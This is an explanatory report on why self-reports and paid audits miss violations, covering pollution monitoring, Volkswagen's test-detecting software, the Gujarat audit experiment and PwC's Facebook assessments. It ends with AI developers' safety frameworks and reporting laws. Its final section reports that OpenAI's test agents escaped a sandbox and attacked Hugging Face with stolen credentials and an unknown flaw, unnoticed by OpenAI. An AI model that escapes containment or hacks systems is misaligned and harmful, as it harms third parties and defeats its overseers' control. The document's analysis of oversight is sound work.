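Regulators sometimes weaken their own checks by announcing them. For years the EPA let many local air-pollution monitors run only one day in six to save money, and published the dates in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images to check pollution on the other five days at 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013.

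Particle pollution was on average 1.6 per cent higher on the unmonitored days, a small gap, roughly the difference between a weekday and a weekend. The gap was over 7 per cent when a county's particle pollution in the previous month had exceeded the level of the annual federal standard, and almost zero when the air had recently been clean. The air improved on monitored days mainly when a bad reading could have had consequences for the county.

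A six-day cycle is useful to a researcher because neither the weather nor the working week follows it. Zou also checked places where the gap should not appear, and found none near monitors that ran every day or near monitors for pollutants with no legal limit. When officials retired a monitor, the gap there closed because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored.

Regulators used these monitors to judge whole counties, not individual companies, so the study cannot show that any particular factory cheated. Local officials also had reason to want good readings, because a county that failed the standard faced tighter rules for its factories and could lose federal highway money. Zou found that officials were about 10 per cent more likely to issue a public air-quality warning on a monitored day. Officials use such warnings to ask people to drive less and use less energy, but the warnings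 explain only part of the pattern. He found the largest gaps in areas with many wood-product makers, which often have spare capacity and can presumably shift production more easily.

*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, a later study by Mu, Rubin and Zou, examined whether local agencies also chose when to measure. One monitor in Jersey City collected a third fewer samples on days when officials had forecast bad air. Across more than 1,300 monitors, the study found clusters with similar gaps in 14 metropolitan areas. These gaps could make a monitor's average pollution reading too low even if each reading was accurate.

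Doubling the frequency of monitoring greatly reduced the gap Zou had found. At sites that measured every third day, it averaged under 0.3 per cent and was not statistically significant. An older EPA estimate put the yearly cost of a site at about $21,000 for measurement every six days and $41,000 for daily measurement. Random dates would also have made the schedule harder to exploit, but the agency considered them too costly to administer.

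### Volkswagen's cars and the emissions test

Zou cites Volkswagen as an example of what polluters can do when they can predict a check. Volkswagen's cars could recognise a test, so the company did not need to know the date.

A car maker needs an EPA certificate to sell a new model in the United States, and it does most of the testing itself. It runs a car on rollers in a laboratory through a published sequence of speeds and sends the agency the results. The EPA retests some models, but for ordinary certification it used the same kind of laboratory test. A fixed test lets makers compare one engine with another, but it also lets a dishonest maker know exactly how the EPA will test its car.

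In the mid-2000s, Volkswagen's engineers concluded that they could not build a diesel car that met the new American limits on nitrogen oxides and would also sell well, so they wrote software to get it through the test. According to the EPA's notice of violation, the software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During the test, the car runs on rollers, so the steering wheel hardly turns, and its speed follows a published sequence. When the software detected these conditions, it ran the emission controls fully. On the road it turned them down, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

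Volkswagen's laboratory figures could therefore be accurate and still misrepresent how its cars would perform on the road. The company also concealed the software in its applications for certificates. Repeating the laboratory test would have confirmed the figures every time. In the model's terms, the EPA could have raised its inspection rate to 100 per cent and the chance of detection would have stayed close to zero.

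Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in tests meant to show that diesels could be clean, not to look for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid for the tests because it expected American models to prove the point to European car makers. In 2013 the engineers drove three diesel cars on the road, with portable equipment in each to measure its exhaust.

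On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it hard to blame the measuring equipment or diesel engines in general. Both Volkswagens passed when the engineers tested them on rollers in a laboratory belonging to California's air regulator.

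Even with these results, regulators took more than a year to get the truth. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it announced a recall that it said would fix the problem. The company later admitted that employees had used software updates to make the cars better at recognising a test. California's regulator tested the recalled cars in 2015 and found that they still polluted far too much on the road.

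The regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the results. That August, an employee told Californian officials about the software, against his superiors' instructions, and Volkswagen formally admitted it in early September. By then the company was almost certain to be exposed and could not sell its new models, so regulators could infer little about its honesty from the confession. The penalties facing the company do not explain the employee's decision as well.

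Volkswagen had some reason to expect a lenient penalty. In 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled claims that they had programmed engines to behave differently in the laboratory than on the highway. Together they paid $83.4 million in penalties and agreed to spend far more on cleaner engines. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, on top of a much larger sum to compensate owners and repair or buy back cars. A company that used the earlier case to estimate S would have estimated far too low.

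That earlier settlement also helped pay for West Virginia University to develop equipment for measuring emissions on the road, and the university gained the expertise that later exposed Volkswagen. The EPA had therefore known since the 1990s that engines could detect its test and that road measurements could reveal this, but it still relied mainly on laboratory tests for new cars.

A week after announcing Volkswagen's violation in September 2015, the EPA told car makers that it would add tests they could not predict. Within six weeks it had found another hidden program, in larger diesel engines that Volkswagen made for Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche cars. Volkswagen at first denied this too.

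### Making self-reports worth having

Self-reports are valuable when speed matters. The crew of a leaking tanker or the operator of a reactor with a stuck valve knows about the danger before any inspector could, and an early call may let others limit the harm. Self-reports are also a cheap way for a regulator to learn about routine failures across thousands of sites, and can help it decide which ones to visit. Even a false report can help prosecutors later, because it may be easier to prove that a company lied than that it polluted. One of Volkswagen's three guilty pleas was for using false statements to import cars.

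A report of no violations deserves the least trust, since a careful company and a dishonest one will file the same statement. In a version of their model with violations of differing seriousness, Kaplow and Shavell concluded that the regulator should inspect companies that report no violations most often. It should inspect those that admit to serious violations least often, because they have already accepted a heavy penalty. In practice, someone would still need to check that they had fixed the problem.

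If any disclosure earns a company fewer inspections, the company can report minor violations, such as late paperwork, and hide serious ones, such as a leaking tank. The regulators in the 2008 version of Toffel and Short's study seem to have guarded against this by reducing inspections mainly for plants with good past records.

Inspections also have to reveal things the company has not prepared for. Carnival's advance teams and Volkswagen's software both defeated checks that took place as planned. The remedies are fairly simple. Inspectors can vary the date, choose the site themselves and measure the same thing in a second way, as the engineers did when they tested the Jetta outside the laboratory. The same precautions apply to auditors' reports and to AI developers' accounts of their own incidents. Without them, a regulator that receives fewer reports of trouble cannot tell whether companies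 have become safer or have stopped worrying about getting caught.

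## Why do auditors paid by the company miss violations, and what corrects it?

A regulator that distrusts self-reports can require a third-party audit, but the company usually picks and pays the auditor, and can hire someone else the next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured how much this arrangement distorts pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors hired in the usual way reported about 85 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. Independent engineers who measured the same drains and chimneys found that 56 per cent were. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a common fund and checked a sample of their readings.

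### How an auditor goes easy on a client

Suppose two firms offer to audit the chemical plant's valve tests. One would watch a test and record the pressure itself. The other would read the log, question the manager and charge half as much. If the manager hires the cheaper firm, the stricter one loses a customer and may lose more unless it relaxes its methods, even though nobody has paid a bribe or told a lie.

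Even an auditor who wants to be accurate can miss many violations. His contract may cover only the plant's log, so he depends on managers to tell him about anything it doesn't record. He also has a reason to interpret ambiguous results in the plant's favor if it might later hire his firm for consulting.

Credit ratings provide some evidence that the prospect of future business influences assessments. Duflo and colleagues describe a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

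Some researchers whom Duflo and colleagues cite believe that, for psychological reasons, auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, new rules on pay would do little good. A lenient auditor also weakens self-reporting, since a company that expects a clean audit has less reason to report its own violations.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. In response, the state's High Court required the most polluting kinds of plant to have an outside audit every year. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board was responsible for about 20,000 plants and could not inspect them all properly. An auditor visited each audited plant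 for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

The court had anticipated conflicts of interest. Each audit team needed four qualified members and new certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor who filed a false report.

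These safeguards did not work, apparently because plants typically paid less than a proper audit cost. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480), while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plant managers said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the samples whose results they reported.

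The board assumed the reports were unreliable and gave them only a cursory review. Industry groups then asked the court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board ignored them, but the court refused.

### The experiment

Working with the board, the researchers listed 633 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, that appeared to need an audit. Just before the 2009 audit season, they randomly chose half of them for a reformed system. They then dropped the plants that turned out to be exempt, using the same criteria for both groups. That left 233 plants in the reformed system and 240 in the ordinary one. The experiment ran for two years and made four changes:

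- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from technical colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the backchecks. The engineers measured the same pollutants in the same places, and their colleges never audited this class of plant themselves.
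- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also backchecked some plants in the ordinary system without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and measured pollution in both groups. The approximate shares below are calculated from their estimates for all pollutants.

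| Readings within the legal limit | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The results for soot and dust from boiler chimneys suggest that many auditors were making numbers up. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 73 per cent of plants were between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The backchecks found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Protecting a client gives an auditor no reason to hide an excellent reading, but an auditor who hasn't measured anything would want to report a number that attracts no attention.

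Plants knew the date of the auditor's visit in advance, so some may really have been cleaner that day, as Carnival's ships were for their inspections. But plants in the reformed system also knew the date, and their auditors' readings were much closer to the backchecks.

A more serious problem is that about three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year, and those plants may have differed from the rest. When the researchers reweighted the data to account for this, the estimated drop in false reports of compliance was 19 percentage points instead of 23, which is still large.

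Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, nine of them in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was auditing a reformed plant, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors. It also does not fit the idea that auditors cannot be impartial, since many became far more accurate once accuracy was in their financial interest. Comparing these firms' readings directly with backchecks also suggested that they reported more accurately at reformed plants, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

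### Did the plants clean up?

About six months after the last audit, the researchers surveyed pollution at the plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own network, describes this as a 28 per cent cut in air and water pollutants. That overstates the effect on air, because nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

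A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system also increased the estimated reduction. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations but remained statistically significant.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cut their pollution were mostly those far above the limit. They did so because the board was much more likely to punish them. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10 per cent of cases when its own inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, compared with more than 70 per cent when they found one above ten times the limit. Even with an accurate audit, a plant slightly over the limit had little reason to spend money on filters.

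Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the reforms at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300, but they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions. The experiment also lasted only two years, so it could not show whether auditors and the engineers checking them would eventually start to collude.

### A package with four parts

The researchers tested random assignment, central payment, backchecks and pay for accuracy as a package because their sample was too small to test each one separately. As a result, nobody knows how much of the improvement any single change would have produced.

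Reported pollution in the reformed system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of 2010, when bonuses for accuracy began. The timing suggests that the bonuses mattered, but the researchers did not assign them at random, and something else may have changed that January. They also found tentative signs that an audit firm reported more accurately at its ordinary plants, where it had expected no checks, if one of its clients had recently been backchecked.

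The researchers also had good reasons to think the changes depended on one another. An auditor who expects no checks can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. Random assignment does not help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. If plants still choose their auditors, an audit firm that faces backchecks can win business by being lenient.

Gujarat nevertheless adopted only part of the package. In 2012 the board's leaders approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academics, but they needed the High Court's consent, which came only in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor officials can choose them. By 2019 the board had still not started the on-site rechecks. A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions. Officials were examining the audit reports instead, which would not reveal an invented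 reading that looked plausible. The experiment gives no estimate of how well this reduced version works.

gulzar05 (2015), a blog on Indian public policy, doubted that anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors are better than auditors hired by the firms they audit. The blog called the old system a straw man, while allowing that the study had helped overcome resistance to reform. It is true that few people would have bet on the old system. But the court's original safeguards had looked sensible too, and without backchecks nobody could have known how badly they were failing.

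India has since extended random assignment to the whole country, in its rules at least. The national government issued new audit rules on 29 August 2025, and registered auditors will be matched with projects at random, according to TaxTMI, an Indian tax and legal information site. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for gaps in transparency and in who holds authority. Hindustan Times' *Indian govt amends environmental guidelines to slash industrial red tape* reports that in January 2026 the government also allowed these private auditors to visit plants and verify compliance. Environmentalists fear that the change will let industry operate unchecked.

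### Which factory auditors record the most violations

Random assignment decides who cannot choose the auditor, but a regulator or a customer still has to decide what kind of auditor to send. Clothing brands and other large buyers face this choice when they have suppliers' factories audited against a code of conduct. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Auditors recorded fewer violations in four situations:

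- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer
- the audit team had visited that supplier before
- the team had less experience or training
- every member of the team was a man

The result on payment fits the evidence from Gujarat. The result on repeat visits is less obvious, since an auditor who knows a factory should know where to look. Familiarity may make auditors less alert or more reluctant to embarrass people they have met, as some of the New York Fed's bank examiners seem to have been. A buyer can act on the other two results without changing who pays, by sending better-trained and mixed teams.

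The factory study counts only the violations that auditors recorded, with no backchecks to show how many they missed. A buyer might also pay for audits mainly at suppliers it already distrusts, and those factories could have more violations to begin with. The Gujarat researchers avoided this problem by choosing plants at random. The factory study covers far more places and can identify features worth testing, but it is weaker evidence that changing one of those features would expose more violations.

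### Facebook and the limits of the question

Many auditors in Gujarat reported false numbers. At Facebook, the problem was more the question the audit was meant to answer, which the company had helped write.

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, put Facebook under an order that required an outside assessment of its privacy practices every two years. The accounting firm PwC carried out the assessments, and for the two years to 11 February 2017 it concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were operating "with sufficient effectiveness", according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of the assessment from the FTC.

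During the same period, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data on an estimated 87 million Facebook users, collected through an app without most of their knowledge. The collection ran from 2014 to 2016, according to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*, so it overlapped with two of PwC's assessments. Facebook learned of it in late 2015, but MIT Technology Review reported that it was not known whether anyone had told PwC. Either the assessment missed the most important privacy failure of the period because it depended on managers to disclose it, or PwC was told and did not think it serious enough to change the conclusion.

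The wording of the assessments helps explain how this could happen. PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants* (2018), the released 2017 assessment, states that PwC examined "Management's Assertion", meaning Facebook's own declaration that it had a working privacy programme. PwC's staff asked questions, made observations and inspected evidence about the controls. In the 2015 assessment, PwC described Facebook's declaration as based on "Company-specific criteria", meaning criteria particular to Facebook rather than taken from a general standard.

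An assessment that accepts a company's design for its controls does not show whether that design protects the public. Facebook's rules had once let apps collect data about a user's friends, so some of the controls may have worked as Facebook designed them. PwC could also say in its defence that it had promised only "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee.

PwC reached a very different verdict in its next report. In June 2019 it told Facebook that it could not complete the assessment, but that if it had, it would have found the controls "were not operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. By then the scandal was public and the FTC was investigating. PwC may have become stricter because it expected scrutiny, or it may have had more information.

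Facebook then paid $5 billion to settle with the FTC and accepted a new order. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the order required chief executive Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance every quarter, and that an independent assessment found gaps and weaknesses in the new privacy programme. The consulting firm Protiviti carried out an assessment under the order. The FTC had a stricter assessment to work with, but according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, the public version was so heavily redacted that outsiders, including Facebook's users, could not judge whether the company was fully complying.

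### The dam at Brumadinho

In September 2018 the German inspection company TÜV SÜD audited a mining-waste dam owned by the mining company Vale near Brumadinho, Brazil, and found that it met the safety requirements. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019, and the mud killed about 270 people. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD & Vale criminal lawsuit* records that Brazilian prosecutors charged both companies and sixteen executives in February 2020. The prosecutors allege that senior people at Vale and TÜV SÜD knew the dam was unsafe, which both companies deny.

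Much of what follows comes from campaign groups or people with a stake in the case, and the courts have not settled it. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary reported drainage problems in March 2018, and its recommendations were largely ignored. Its engineers then found that the dam fell short of the required safety factor, the ratio of a dam's strength to the forces acting on it. They allegedly changed the method of calculation instead of refusing the certificate.

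A commentary published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre draws on an investigation by a committee that Vale's board set up. In that account, TÜV SÜD lowered the minimum safety factor to below what it had measured at the dam, citing a scientific article that was never meant to set such a minimum. It also accepted a much larger consultancy contract from Vale at about the time of the audit. Vale's committee had some interest in finding fault with the auditor, although the contract also reflects badly on Vale.

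*When commodity traders get caught*, by the Swiss campaign group Public Eye, reports that a rival firm had refused to certify the dam before Vale turned to TÜV SÜD. It also reports that one of TÜV SÜD's experts had warned of the danger in internal emails, and that the inspectors issued the certificate because they feared losing the client. If this is right, the engineers were competent enough to see the problem, and better training would not have changed the result.

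TÜV SÜD responded that the declaration it sent to Vale described the dam's condition at the time and came with a very comprehensive report. In May 2026, Munich prosecutors said they expected to finish their own investigation by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The rival firm's reported refusal suggests a simple safeguard, which is to require any auditor who declines to certify a dam to tell the regulator. The owner would then gain much less by seeking a second opinion, because the regulator would know that one qualified firm had refused and could ask any firm that later certified the dam why it disagreed. Banning auditors from selling consultancy to audit clients would remove another source of pressure, though they would still want to keep the audit contract.

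### After Enron: a public inspector of auditors

American financial regulators restricted auditors' consulting work in this way after the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001. Enron had hidden debts and overstated its profits while its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen had earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work.

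The U.S. Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limited the other services that an auditor may sell to a client, and gave the job of hiring the auditor to independent directors instead of managers. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. The board's inspectors regularly review a selection of each firm's audits, and they inspect the largest firms every year.

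The reform stopped well short of what the researchers tried in Gujarat, because companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator had urged Congress to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. One argument against this is that a new auditor needs time to learn a large company's books, so frequent changes could lead to more mistakes. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in such cases a regulator could assign auditors for several years at a time.

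Public inspection began at different times for different companies, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, by Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, uses these differences in timing to measure its effect. The paper finds that after oversight began, investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news and trading responded more to its annual report. Investors are more likely to trade on figures they believe, so this is good evidence that inspection made company accounts more credible.

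It is weaker evidence that the accounts became more accurate. Investors might trust an auditor more just because they know someone inspects it. The researchers in Gujarat could return to the chimney and measure again, but an outsider cannot easily remeasure a company's profits.

PCAOB inspectors mostly review an auditor's files and do not repeat the whole audit. A similar review of safety audits would catch some failures better than others. If the accounts of Brumadinho are right, an inspector reading TÜV SÜD's file could have seen that the engineers had lowered the required safety factor until the dam passed. An inspector reading PwC's file could have seen how much of the assessment relied on Facebook's own description of its controls, though not necessarily anything Facebook had kept from PwC. An invented pollution reading in Gujarat would have looked much like a real one on paper, so the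 inspector would have had to measure the chimney's emissions to detect it.

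## What do AI developers report about their own safety, and has it been reliable?

AI developers have had no public inspector like the one that has overseen American auditors since the Enron reforms, so outsiders have judged their safety mostly from what the companies publish. These publications have become longer and more detailed since 2023, and California law has required some of them since January 2026. But even an honest company can report only the failures it notices. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke out of a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

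### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour by trying to provoke it (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

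AI companies made a second set of promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each company that signed agreed to publish a safety framework explaining which risks it would consider intolerable, how it would test for them and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the intolerable level.

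A typical framework consists of conditional promises. For example, if tests show that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it. The company chooses the tests, the threshold and the safeguards, and then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, made some of these promises enforceable. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework and follow it. The law also requires several kinds of report:

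| What the developer must provide | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Its safety framework | The public | Reviewed at least yearly; significant changes published within 30 days, with reasons |
| A report on each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played | The public | At or before release |
| A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
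| A report of any "critical safety incident" | The same office | Within 15 days of discovering it |

If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or whether the developer is following its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

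One weakness of the duty to report incidents is that the 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly will have less to report.

The second is the narrow definition of an incident. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Otherwise, it generally counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If an agent breaks into another company's servers and hurts nobody, the developer's lawyers could plausibly argue that the law does not require a report.

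The emergency office also keeps individual incident reports confidential and will publish only an anonymised summary each year from 2027, so outsiders cannot compare what a company tells the state with what it tells the public.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter deadline. A large developer must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, so the deadline depends on the company noticing the incident and recognising what it is. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its reporting rules were still untested in early December 2026.

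### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

Nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept the 2023 commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from the outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. They then searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it met each indicator. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

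The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, ahead of Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple scored lowest, with 13. The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average, 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

These scores measure disclosure, and a company may do more or less than it discloses. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could keep the others without publishing any evidence. It might have a good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights, since the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points. But for each of the three weight-security indicators, at least one company had published evidence, so the others could probably have disclosed something without much danger.

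Companies could also score points they had done little to earn. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-made sound and images. Half of the companies did not make models that produce sound or images, and most of those passed because the promise did not apply to them. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that undercut it. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

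The vague wording of the commitments made such choices hard to avoid. When companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", a researcher has to decide what counts as keeping that commitment. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been kept, and that companies publish a progress report after about six months. This would make the scores more meaningful, but they would still depend on evidence supplied by the companies.

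### Twelve safety frameworks

In their December 2025 review, Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored how much companies had promised in twelve frameworks. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

The reviewers found the same gaps in most of the frameworks:

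- No company scored above 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.
- Most scored close to zero for committing to look for dangers they had not already listed.
- Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.
- Most used phrases such as "may consider" about major decisions like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say.

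The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. The reviewers based their criteria on a risk-management framework that the companies had never agreed to meet, and whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was also one of the reviewers. The reviewers accept that low scores may be natural in a field with so little experience of managing these risks. A fairer comparison may be with what other AI companies have already promised. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median, so the typical company could have promised much more by adopting practices already in other companies' frameworks.

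A company can also score well on its framework without following it. The reviewers assessed companies' written frameworks and warn that these may not reflect what the companies do. PwC's favourable opinion of Facebook's privacy controls had a similar limitation, though PwC did inspect some internal evidence.

The two studies are more useful for finding where a company has made no checkable promise, such as when its framework sets no measurable limit on risk. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks do more to help companies improve their own risk management than to help others hold those companies to account.

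### OpenAI's framework and GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over OpenAI's framework in February 2026 showed how much a few words can matter. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first release that OpenAI treated, as a precaution, as having "High" cybersecurity capability under the framework.

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that the release violated the framework and therefore SB 53. It read the framework as requiring extra safeguards for a model with High cybersecurity capability, to protect against misbehaviour such as the model deceiving its supervisors or sabotaging safety research. It said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

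OpenAI disagreed, saying the framework required those safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for long periods without human help. It said it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts. It was confident it had complied with SB 53, it said, but conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous.

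An outsider would need a settled reading of the framework and good evidence about the model's autonomy to decide who was right. OpenAI wrote the framework and held most of the evidence. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so even its own staff relied partly on judgement. The agents that attacked Hugging Face five months later ran on newer models, so the attack does not show that OpenAI misjudged this model.

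The ambiguity is a fault in the framework, whoever was right about the model. When a contract is unclear, courts often interpret it against the party that drafted it. Regulators could do the same with safety frameworks, which would give developers a reason to fix unclear wording before a release instead of after a complaint.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. In its first framework, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. It dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

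Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. The company that stopped would also find it harder to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act, and that tests for dangerous abilities were less conclusive than it had hoped. It replaced the pledge with a promise of regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals.

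The argument about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A promise to pause is useful mainly because it applies even when pausing would hurt the company. If every developer adopted the new condition, none would pause in a close race, however dangerous the models became, because none would have a significant lead. Stelling and colleagues had warned two months earlier that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

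Anthropic did make the change openly and give its reasons, which the reviewers had found missing from some other companies' revisions. SB 53 allows such changes if the company publishes them with a justification. A company can therefore follow its framework fully every year while promising less each time, much as PG&E met its tree-clearance target after lowering it. The framework that earned Anthropic the highest score in December was out of date by the end of February, so anyone checking a developer's record needs the old versions of its framework as well as the current one.

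### The attack on Hugging Face

AI agents are systems that take a series of actions on a computer without a person directing each one. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach its servers, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

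OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, the company has said it did not learn of its loss of control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

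If OpenAI's account is true, it is evidence of poor detection rather than concealment. It still weakens any assurance the company gave before July that its testing was under control, because OpenAI lacked the information to know whether it was. Hugging Face was also well placed to notice and trace an intrusion. A hospital or a small business might have taken much longer and might not have known whom to call.

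OpenAI responded by promising stronger controls on its agents and more isolated places to test them. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing such incidents and committed to favouring transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and followed it with a subpoena. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. No court has yet tested the complaint's allegations.

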